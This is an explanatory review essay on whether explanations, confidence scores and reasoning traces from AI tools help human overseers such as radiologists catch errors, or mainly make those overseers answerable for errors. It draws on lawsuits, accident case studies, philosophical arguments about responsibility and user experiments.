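# Explanations of AI Output and the Blame Placed on Human Overseers

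## The claim and how it can be tested

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having a person review an AI system's output and accept, correct or reject it. Hospitals use it for diagnostic software and employers for systems that rank job applicants, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. The reviewer often also sees a picture of the part of the input that affected the output, an estimate of how likely the output is to be right, or the text that a language model wrote before its answer. Supporters expect this information to help people catch errors. Critics say that it rarely does, and that it mainly makes reviewers answerable for errors they could not have caught. These two claims, about what reviewers can do before a harm and what happens to them afterwards, need separate evidence.

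### A radiologist and a wrong finding

Suppose a radiologist uses an AI tool to help read a chest X-ray. The tool reports a consolidation (a patch of lung filled with fluid, as in pneumonia), lays a heat map over the lower right lung and gives the finding a score of 88 out of 100. The radiologist looks at the highlighted area, agrees and reports pneumonia, but the patch is a tumour. A year later the patient, whose cancer has spread, sues the radiologist. The patient's lawyer shows the jury the heat map and points out that the tool had marked the right spot and the radiologist had looked at it.

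The case is invented, but it uses a kind of display found in real tools. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* describes a commercial tool that detects ten kinds of finding and shows a heat map with a score from 0 to 100 for each. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* describes another tool, in routine hospital use, that counts a finding as positive only if it scores above the manufacturer's threshold of 50. The lower scores were unavailable for that study. Under such a design, a score of 47 for a tumour would count as negative, and no overlay would mark it. The radiologist's mistake is also plausible. In one experiment described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when a supposed AI suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

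A real lawsuit comes fairly close. In August 2015 Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to an Alabama clinic for heart tests because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic sent the measurements to a company, HeartWise, whose software compared them with preset screening protocols. Its report put his heart ultrasound in the "normal" range, and a doctor later testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film itself. Sampson died that October of an inherited heart condition. In May 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court rejected his widow's negligence claim against HeartWise (published by Justia as *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*), partly because interpreting scans and diagnosing "clearly belonged" to the clinic's doctors. She had not alleged that the protocols were inaccurate, an error for which the company would have been responsible. The court revived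 her fraud claim against HeartWise over its promotional material. It also revived the negligence claims against the doctors on a procedural ground, without finding them at fault. The case is only an analogue of AI oversight, because the software did no more than sort test results into normal and abnormal.

### Who oversees, and with what information

The radiologist in the invented case is the overseer, the person who reviews an AI system's output, can accept or reject it, and may have to answer for the result. The developer is the company that builds the tool or puts it on the market (the EU AI Act calls it the "provider"). The deployer is the hospital, which bought the tool, assigned the radiologist to check it, and decided how many scans to schedule per hour. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when something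 goes wrong, and judges its effectiveness by the harm it prevents. The paper notes that one person can be both user and overseer, such as a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool and also corrects it.

The overseer may receive three kinds of information with an output.

A post-hoc explanation is produced after the output, either by a separate method or by the model in response to a further request. Examples include a heat map and a language model's reply when someone asks it to justify an answer. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) contrasts such explanations with transparent models, such as a simple linear regression, which a person can follow step by step without a separate explanation.

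A confidence score is a number or phrase for how likely the output is to be right, such as the 88 in the invented case or "probably pneumonia". Strictly speaking, it gives only a degree of certainty, not a reason for the output.

A reasoning trace, also called chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. For the same X-ray, it might read, "The patient has a fever and the shadow has soft edges. Both fit an infection, so pneumonia is more likely than a tumour." Users of the best-known models seldom see the trace itself. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary.

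An explanation, in the broad sense, is any information offered to show why a system gave an output, whether or not it is accurate. Its faithfulness is how accurately it describes what caused the output. A perfectly faithful heat map would establish that the tool relied on the coloured patch, but the radiologist would still not know whether the patch was pneumonia or a tumour. A justification that a model makes up afterwards can still be useful if it includes a claim that the overseer can check and find false. A usable explanation is one that makes the overseer better at telling right outputs from wrong ones under the caseload and time limits of the actual job.

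Oversight requires more than a usable explanation. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and fitting intentions. An explanation mostly affects the overseer's knowledge. If the hospital ignores every objection to the tool, the radiologist has what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", and a heat map can't change that.

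### Blame, liability and professional sanction

After the missed tumour, colleagues, relatives or jurors may blame the radiologist, meaning they judge the radiologist to be at fault. A court may impose liability, which is the legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. The radiologist may also face professional sanctions, in which a medical board suspends their licence or the hospital withdraws permission to practise there. Accountability is the general word for having to answer in any of these ways.

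Blame and legal liability often fall on different parties. Under vicarious liability, which *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) proposes to extend to companies that deploy AI, an employer must pay for the whole share of fault that a court assigns to its employee. Observers may put all the blame on a radiologist while the hospital pays. Experimental evidence of more blame is therefore not evidence of more liability, and a statute that protects doctors from lawsuits need not protect their reputations.

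The radiologist's existing liability also matters. A radiologist who misreads a scan without any AI can lose a malpractice suit. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) reports that US doctrine generally leaves negligence liability with the physician when AI is involved, and that vendors' exposure remains limited. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts also place responsibility on the professional who confirms or rejects an AI suggestion. None of this liability comes from the heat map, so blaming the explanation would require showing that the radiologist answers for more with the heat map than with the same AI finding alone.

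Much of the criticism does not make that comparison. In McCombs School of Business' *Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?* (2025), the management scholar Shefali Patil says that AI is "shifting liability onto physicians", who must now know when to override it. The American Medical Association wants doctors who use AI products as intended to be protected from liability, and Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports its worry that a physician may be unable to verify the data behind a plausible recommendation. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes human overseers as "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for a system's failure. These complaints concern AI assistance, or putting a human in charge of it. Lima and colleagues come closer by arguing that explanations themselves create a false impression of control and so invite scapegoating,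 but they are mainly concerned with the people an algorithm makes decisions about, such as patients and job applicants. It is an open question whether their argument also applies to overseers, who have at least some power to reject the output.

However, Lima and colleagues observe that one purpose of research on explainable AI is to make it easier to hold humans responsible. Greater accountability for the overseer is then an intended effect, and it can be fair. If the heat map really enabled the radiologist to spot the tumour, a patient could reasonably expect more care from a radiologist who had the map.

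### Four possible outcomes

A blame shift occurs when an overseer becomes more accountable for a harm without becoming correspondingly more able to prevent it. To find one, researchers have to test whether the information improved the overseer's discrimination (the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones) and whether it made the overseer more accountable.

| | Accountability rises | Accountability does not rise |
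|---|---|---|
| Discrimination improves | Matched burden: the radiologist catches more wrong findings and answers more strictly for the rest | Plain help: the radiologist catches more wrong findings and answers for the rest as before |
| Discrimination does not improve | Blame shift: the radiologist catches no more wrong findings but answers more strictly for them | No effect: the heat map changes neither the reading nor the lawsuit |

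Only the lower left cell supports the critics. The table is less precise than the definition because it ignores degrees of improvement. A heat map that helped the radiologist a little but doubled the chance of losing in court would fall in the upper left cell and still shift some blame.

The word "mainly" makes the critics' claim harder to test. The claim is about which of two effects is larger, so someone has to measure both, preferably for the same information and the same kind of task. A user experiment can show that explanations fail to help, and a juror experiment can show that people blame the overseer more for having had them, but neither result establishes the other. The two effects also have no common unit. "Mainly" is justified if discrimination does not change and accountability clearly rises. If both rise, the answer depends on how much extra accountability one thinks a caught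 error is worth.

Accountability also needs to be measured per missed error. Suppose overseers miss 12 errors without an explanation and observers blame them for 40% of these, or 4.8 on average. With an explanation, they miss 15 and observers blame them for 50%, or 7.5. Of the 2.7 additional cases of blame, 1.2 would have arisen at the old rate because the overseers missed three more errors. The other 1.5 come from harsher judgement of the same kind of mistake. An experiment can isolate this harsher judgement by describing the same error to everyone and varying only what the overseer saw. Blame could also fall. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that mock jurors ruled against physicians less often once they learned the AI's error rate.

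### Measuring whether an overseer can tell right from wrong

Overseers can fail by accepting wrong outputs, which is overreliance, or by rejecting right ones. Two rates measure these failures separately. H is the share of right outputs that the overseer accepts, and F is the share of wrong outputs accepted. Palod and colleagues call H "correct judgment" and F "misjudgment". Accuracy combines both failures in one figure. It is the number of right outputs accepted plus the number of wrong outputs rejected, divided by the total number of outputs.

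Take 100 invented outputs, 80 right and 20 wrong, and one overseer who reviews them with and without an explanation.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, of 80 | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 20 | 12 | 15 |
| H | 0.875 | 0.95 |
| F | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy | 78% | 81% |
| d' | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Accuracy rises by three points even though missed errors rise from 12 to 15. Right outputs are four times as common as wrong ones, and the overseer correctly accepts six more of them, which outweighs the three additional missed errors. An overseer who accepted all 100 outputs without reading them would score 80%, better than the careful overseer without the explanation. Since the explanation prevents six needless rejections but adds three missed errors, it does more harm than good if a missed error is more than twice as harmful as a needless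 rejection, as it usually would be in cancer diagnosis.

To separate discrimination from a general readiness to accept, psychologists use d' ("d-prime"), a measure from signal detection theory, which Gaube and colleagues also apply to the monitoring of AI:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on the standard bell curve below which that proportion of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1. An overseer who accepts right and wrong outputs at the same rate has a d' of zero, whatever that rate is. One who accepts 69% of right outputs and 31% of wrong ones has a d' of about 1.

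In the example, the explanation has made the overseer more willing to accept outputs but hardly any better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The value of d' is 1.15 − 0.25 = 0.90 without the explanation and 1.64 − 0.67 = 0.97 with it. The gain of 0.07 is much smaller than its standard error, which is about 0.5 because there are so few wrong outputs. If the overseer's discrimination had not changed and H had reached 0.95 only because they accepted outputs more readily, they would have let through between 15 and 16 wrong outputs.

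A weakness of d' is that it assumes the overseer's impressions of right and of wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width. It therefore counts a step from 0.875 to 0.95 as larger than a step of the same size near 0.5. In the example, d' rises slightly even though the plain difference H − F falls from 0.275 to 0.20. When the two measures disagree like this, it is safer to look at H and F themselves than to claim that discrimination has improved or worsened.

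Equal accuracy can be just as misleading, as an experiment by Palod and colleagues illustrates. They asked high-school graduates to judge AI answers to hard science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong. Participants who read the reasoning trace and participants who read arguments for and against the answer were both right 60.4% of the time. However, the trace readers accepted 54.0% of the wrong answers and 75.0% of the right ones, compared with 46.9% and 67.7% for the other group. These rates give a d' of 0.57 for the trace readers and 0.54 for the others, so the two groups discriminated between right and wrong answers about equally well, although Palod and colleagues credit only the two-sided arguments with better discrimination.

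## Philosophical arguments about explanation and responsibility

A statistic such as d' cannot settle whether it is fair to blame an overseer. Some philosophers defend explanations as a matter of fairness. They argue that responsibility requires knowing what one is doing, so an overseer who has to decide without an explanation is often not responsible for the result. Their opponents reply that a person in charge of an AI system attracts blame whether or not they have the knowledge and power that would justify it.

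### The responsibility gap

The defence starts from a problem that the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in 2004. People normally hold a machine's user responsible for misusing it and its manufacturer responsible for building it badly. Both judgements assume that someone could control the machine and predict what it would do. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory weakens that assumption for both. Matthias called the result a responsibility gap, in which "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to assume responsibility for them (quoted in *The Start Button Problem*, 2025).

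Philosophers disagree about whether the responsibility gap can be closed and whether it needs to be. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) contrasts fatalists, who think the gap has no solution, with deflationists, who think existing institutions can handle the remaining cases. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) treat the gap as a real problem and argue that it can be closed in many cases by giving a human overseer an explanation of the AI's output.

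Baum and colleagues imagine a company whose fully automated hiring system ranks a Black woman called April last because of her race and sex. Nobody at the company excluded her, so she has nobody to blame. They give two reasons for wanting someone to be open to blame. A manager who can expect blame for a bad decision has a motive to decide carefully. Justice also gives April a claim to have someone to blame, unlike the victim of a natural disaster, because people set up and used the system that wronged her. They admit that this second reason is open to dispute, since April may need only someone who can give the reasons for the rejection and regret it, without deserving her anger.

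### How an explanation could make an overseer responsible

The argument of Baum and colleagues has five premises:

1. When a high-stakes decision wrongs someone, there should be a person whom it is fair to hold responsible for that decision.
2. Developers and managers often cannot be that person, because they did not make the decision and may have had no way to foresee it.
3. The organisation therefore often needs a person who sees each recommendation and decides whether to follow it.
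4. People are directly responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing, under the descriptions that matter.
5. Without an explanation of the recommendation, the person who decides is often not in that position.

It follows that the overseer often needs an explanation in order to be responsible.

Much of the argument depends on the claim about developers and managers. Since they did not make the decision, they can be responsible only indirectly, through some earlier fault such as careless testing. When many people and firms have contributed to a system, it is hard to say whose fault led to the harm, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Even a well-tested system can give a biased output when unusual facts combine, and developers often lack the data they would need to check for bias, such as data on sexual orientation. They may also have built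 the least biased system possible, in which case they did nothing wrong even though a few outputs are unfair. Baum and colleagues make exceptions for low-stakes decisions and for those that leave no time to involve a person. They would also accept a responsibility gap for self-driving cars if the cars turn out to be much safer than human drivers.

The knowledge condition is easiest to see in one of their examples. Someone flips a light switch and, through a freak set of circumstances, electrocutes a neighbour. That person is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. In a second case, a human resources manager, Herbert, makes the final decision about April. An accredited system that he has good reason to trust recommends rejecting her. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but he has no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her, so he is not responsible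 for the discrimination. An explanation might change that. If it listed her university, hobbies and postcode as the decisive factors, Herbert might notice that the university is a historically Black college.

Their main case is a disagreement between Herbert and the system. Herbert reads the ten best applications himself and puts April in his top three because of her Yale grades, work experience and foreign language, but the system leaves her out of its top three. The system may be biased, or it may have found that people with April's qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert's reasons are good but not conclusive. Without an explanation he cannot tell whether he or the system is right, so either choice would be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues conclude that an unexplained recommendation is pointless when it matches the overseer's judgement and undermines the overseer's responsibility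 when it conflicts with that judgement. Calling a matching recommendation pointless goes too far, since agreement between two independent judgements is some evidence that both are right. Baum and colleagues also concede that Herbert could sometimes decide by track record, if his own and the system's differ and someone has measured them.

To settle the disagreement, an explanation has to state the main facts on which the system relied, whether each counted for or against April, and how heavily. Baum and colleagues rule out stories made up afterwards but accept approximations, such as a simpler model that behaves like the original one on similar cases. The heat map and score in the invented X-ray case fall well short of this standard. The map shows which part of the image the tool relied on, but not whether the edges of the patch counted towards pneumonia or had no effect. So even if the argument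 is sound, it does not show that a radiologist is responsible for a missed tumour merely because the screen showed a heat map and a score.

Herbert also has an advantage many overseers lack, because he formed his opinion before he saw the system's. Sterz and colleagues point out that a judge who has seen a high risk score tends to notice the facts that fit it. One possible remedy they mention is to withhold the output until the person has reached a judgement. A radiologist who first looks at a scan with the tool's marks on it may agree with them, leaving no disagreement for an explanation to resolve.

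### Elish's moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) looked at what happened to operators after real accidents. She compares an operator who absorbs the blame to a car's crumple zone, except that the operator protects the technology rather than the driver.

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline attributing the accident primarily to human error. But the plant's managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident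 began, and had chosen to keep the reactor running.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The cockpit gave the pilots plenty of information, but some of it was misleading. Once the nose was extremely high, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. American news reports stressed the pilots' failure to understand the situation. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft.

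Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The technicians could not have known, except from patients who complained of pain, and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. The three accidents suggest, but cannot establish, that operators attract blame when they have some information and escape it when they have none. The Therac-25 cases also became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and Elish thinks that moral crumple zones form mostly immediately after a publicised accident.

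Her evidence is mostly news coverage and official reports. She limits her claim to how people perceive blame, mainly in America, and leaves legal liability aside. She also accepts that the operators' mistakes contributed to the Three Mile Island accident. She objects that the public focused on those mistakes and overlooked the people who had designed, managed and regulated the plant.

Both sides of the debate cite the March 2018 accident in which a self-driving Uber with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Baum and colleagues call the driver the most salient candidate for responsibility, though not the only one, and they see providing such an easily found candidate as an advantage of human oversight. Elish notes that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. Uber's self-driving mode also disabled the car's built-in safety features, which would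 probably have stopped it in time. The driver had been looking down shortly before the crash and so may have been at fault. But an operator who is easy to find is also convenient to blame, regardless of how much the operator could have done to prevent the accident.

### How organisations can use overseers and explanations

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight. Such policies let an agency use a doubtful algorithm as long as a person checks it, although most of the research he reviews finds that people are bad at this. The agency can then praise the algorithm as better than human judgement and, when something goes wrong, blame the person who should have caught it.

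In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The three companies behind the system and the police chief, who had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time, blamed the people who had used it. A detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Green agrees that the investigators could have been more thorough, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use. Nothing in the case depended on an explanation of the system's output, however, so it shows only that assigning an overseer can shift blame.

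Several of the policies Green discusses recommend explanations as a way to make oversight "meaningful". He replies that explanations have not improved people's use of algorithmic predictions and can increase their trust in wrong ones. He makes a similar complaint about warnings. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing, provided that it came with a list of concerns about the tool. Judges learn both that the score is valuable and that it may be wrong. Green thinks this requirement eased the court's worries without reducing the harm that a bad score can do.

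Lima and colleagues draw on a theory of meaningful human control, which requires, among other things, that somebody understand what a system can do and what effects it will have. They think a post-hoc explanation makes the person who receives it appear to have this understanding, usually falsely. For example, a bank's system might tell a rejected applicant that she has too little collateral, which gives her nothing she can act on. Developers who want to avoid responsibility for the system can then point to the control she supposedly had.

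This argument is about people subject to a decision, and Lima and colleagues leave the responsibility of users to future work. An overseer has at least some real control. Their argument about the algorithm itself might even help the overseer, because a system that gives reasons can look like an agent that deserves blame, which might draw some blame away from the person in charge. This concern dates back to at least 1996, when the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed the computer as scapegoat among four barriers to accountability, as Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) recall in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*.

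Applied to overseers, the argument would have to rest on hindsight. After a harm, everyone knows which output was wrong, and an explanation that was on the screen at the time makes the error look easier to catch than it was. The overseer could have rejected the output, but the explanation may not have helped them tell that they should.

The developer or deployer chooses which explanation to display. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) compares ten methods of producing a counterfactual explanation, which names a change that would have reversed a decision, for one applicant refused credit. One method found no explanation. Among the other nine, one pointed to the lack of a bank account and another to the applicant's other investments. A provider can pick whichever suits it without stating anything false. The paper warns that a carmaker could choose an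 explanation that attributes an accident to human error, but it cites no real case. Experiments such as one by Lima and others (2023) can test whether an explanation makes observers judge an overseer more harshly.

### What an explanation leaves out

Neither side doubts that responsibility requires knowledge and control. Baum and colleagues rest their argument on knowledge and mostly leave control aside. Kevin Baum is also among the authors of the paper by Sterz and colleagues, which covers both. Of their four conditions for effective oversight, three are enough for moral responsibility: causal power, self-control and epistemic access (knowledge of the situation). Hence their formula:

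Effectiveness = Moral responsibility + Fitting intentions

Sterz and colleagues also list what helps and hinders each condition. Making a system understandable helps only epistemic access, whereas training can help all four conditions. Exhaustion harms epistemic access, self-control and intentions. Time pressure harms epistemic access and, in extreme cases, causal power, as when an override button works for only a split second.

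People can also receive information they are unable to use. Elish judges that the Air France pilots had enough information to recover the plane, but two of them had spent most of their careers monitoring an autopilot, and they had to act within minutes amid a confusion of alarms. Lack of control may also affect how much people think they know. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. Outsiders might not share the overseers' view of their part in the crash.

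Sterz and colleagues expect accountability to both help and hinder oversight. It may make overseers more attentive, but those who must file a report after every override may accept an output they doubt if they cannot say why they doubt it. An explanation of the output could make this worse, since it gives them a ready justification for accepting the output and none for rejecting it.

If responsibility requires epistemic access, an explanation that leaves overseers no better at recognising errors has not made them responsible for those errors. The defenders' own premises then count against blaming the overseers. Defenders could reply that responsibility requires only that an overseer was in a position to know. Herbert would have been in that position if the explanation named the historically Black college and he ignored it. This reply is fair for one careless overseer, but it is much weaker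 if most competent people fail with the same explanation, caseload and time limit, because it is then hard to argue that any of them was in a position to know. Much of the philosophical dispute therefore depends on what user experiments find.

### Signing off without understanding

Ignorance is not always an excuse. Baum and colleagues accept that people who neglect a duty to stay informed can be indirectly responsible for what follows. One might therefore object to the crumple-zone argument on the grounds that an overseer who approves an output without understanding it has made a choice and is culpable for it. The radiologist could have read the scan without the tool, asked a colleague or refused to sign. An explanation strengthens the objection, because someone who was shown the reasons and did not read them has less excuse than someone who was shown no reasons.

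A reviewer's responsibility depends largely on whether refusing was a real option. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a person who reviews 300 proposals a day. That allows 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day without breaks. The book argues that this reviewer's approvals transfer no responsibility, because the reviewer has neither the authority nor the information to prevent a failure, and that the approvals are instead "evidence of the oversight design's failure". On this view, oversight under the AI Act is a safeguard that the deployer must provide, and the organisation remains accountable. The book presents this as a proposition and notes that no court has yet divided responsibility between the party an AI agent acts for and the person who reviews its actions.

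An overseer can also lack a real choice because of the job itself. *Unsafe at any AUC* gives the example of a nurse whose job has become checking a medical chatbot, and who takes the blame when it recommends the wrong drug for a patient. Such a nurse may be unable to refuse the task without losing the job.

These replies do not excuse everyone. Some overseers have enough time and standing to object, and even an overworked one can often tell a manager that proper checking is impossible. Baum and colleagues hold that people are responsible for an action under a particular description. An overworked reviewer who knows that the checks are a sham may then be responsible for approving outputs without checking them, but not for the particular wrong that slipped through. The managers who set the pace share that fault if they knew, or should have known, that nobody could check so fast. Similarly,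 Baum and colleagues allow that if Herbert lacks the background knowledge to use an explanation, someone else may be indirectly responsible for not preparing him.

### Green's remedy

Green wants to move the main check from the individual overseer to the institution. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, a government agency would have to justify it in writing. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the agency would have to consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how well the algorithm has done in rigorous tests. It would also need evidence from laboratory experiments, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, that people can oversee the algorithm as proposed. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, and the agency would have to keep monitoring the algorithm after adoption. Cambridge,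 Massachusetts, has had a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018. Under these rules, an agency could not count an explanation as a safeguard without evidence that it helps.

Green would still hold overseers accountable for some failures, but would limit their accountability depending on whether the agency should have been using the algorithm and whether anyone could reasonably expect overseers to catch its errors. This approach fits the knowledge and control conditions for responsibility better than full blame or complete immunity would.

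One objection is that Green presumes too readily that oversight fails. Sterz and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. People have caught automated systems' errors, and better design can help them do so. In one method, the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen minimum probability. If the set has one answer, the system decides, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. Restricting people's choices this way made joint decisions more accurate on certain tasks. Green does not deny that such improvements are possible, but he would make agencies prove them first, which could delay useful tools.

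Green admits that getting the public to participate remains an open challenge. Agency leaders could also use formal approval as a new excuse, pointing to the vote as they now point to the overseer. Private hospitals and employers have no city council to review their software, so his second stage would need a substitute there.

The remedy also would not give April what Baum and colleagues think she deserves. An agency might adopt a hiring system on good evidence and after a public vote, and the system could still reject an applicant unfairly. Leaders who followed the required procedure would have done nothing wrong, and the overseer might have had no way to notice the error. Baum and colleagues mention compensation for cases in which nobody can fairly take the blame. The law can require it without proof of fault, as when a car's registered keeper has to pay for damage the car causes.

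## Experiments with post-hoc explanations and confidence scores

Researchers can test directly whether explanations help competent people catch errors. In a typical experiment, all participants get advice from the same AI system, but only some also see an explanation or a confidence score. In most of these experiments, seeing the explanation or score did not improve overall accuracy, and in several, explanations made people accept more wrong advice. Accuracy improved most clearly in tasks where the explanation made the answer quick to check.

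### Average effects

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected joint performance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to these features and more to how people and AI systems divide the work.

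Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more than explanations or confidence scores did. One of the pooled experiments used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every suggestion. At classifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, as a tool becomes more accurate, its overseers will be more like the people judging hotel reviews, who lowered accuracy by overruling the AI.

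Since overall performance mixes the effects on right and wrong advice, this null result could still hide a rise in accepted errors.

### Right advice and wrong advice

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) looked separately at the effects of the AI's right and wrong advice. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. Many earlier experiments had used an AI far more accurate than the participants, so anything that increased trust in the AI also increased accuracy. This study instead used cases on which the AI did about as well as people, giving the right answer on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Participants earned a bonus for correct answers.

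One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's suggestion with its confidence score. The remaining groups also saw an explanation. Reviews had coloured highlights on the phrases that favoured the suggested answer, and logic questions came with a short written argument. Some versions also explained the second most likely answer. People judged 82% of beer reviews correctly alone, 89% with the suggestion and score, and 88% when they also saw highlights for the suggested answer. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the suggestion and score alone in any of the three tasks.

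These averages combine two opposite effects. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the suggested answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Beer reviews had only two possible answers, so the explanations must have led people to accept more of the AI's suggestions on that task, both right and wrong.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw highlights for the suggested answer did 5% better than people who saw only the score. Most of the AI's mistakes in this task were on reviews that people working alone usually judged correctly. Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants noticed these obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less.

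Participants' opinions of the AI's help did not reliably reflect their accuracy. On the logic questions, one group saw expert-written arguments that covered the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. In that group, 63% called the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only the confidence score, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. A hospital that asked its radiologists whether they liked the heat maps would therefore learn little about whether the maps helped them.

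### Clinicians and image explanations

Bansal's participants were laypeople, and experts might use explanations better. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states. According to HealthDay (2023), the clinicians read nine short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. Two cases came without AI, to establish a baseline. For six others, the clinicians saw an AI prediction, and chance determined whether they also saw image explanations.

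Some of the predictions came from standard models and others from models with a deliberate, systematic bias. Clinicians' accuracy rose with the standard models, by 4.4% in the paper's headline result, but fell with the biased ones even though the explanations revealed the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations marked features with no bearing on the diagnosis, such as thin bones in patients older than 80.

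This result suggests that explanations can fail to help even when they accurately show what a model relied on. A clinician still has to notice that the highlighted area is irrelevant and decide to discount the prediction. Even then, knowing that the model relied on the bones does not tell the clinician what is wrong with the patient's lungs.

Other medical experiments have had mixed results. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with AI predictions, and then with a map of the image areas that had influenced each prediction. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions. Adding the maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

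Explanations did improve average accuracy in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a study in which 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with AI predictions alone and with explanations added. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to recognising melanomas and harmless lesions, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. The average gain was statistically significant, but it does not show whether the dermatologists rejected more wrong predictions or just accepted more right ones. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, an earlier experiment with 116 participants, found no significant gain in accuracy over the AI's predictions alone.

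### Why people accept wrong advice

People treat an explanation as a sign of competence. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people seldom study each explanation and instead decide whether to follow the AI based on a general impression of how good it is. An explanation can improve that impression even if nobody checks its content.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect with language models. They asked 179 people how likely a model's answers were to be right. Some answers came with a long explanation, some with a short one, and some with only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

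Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect discrimination yields 1. The average was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare phrases.

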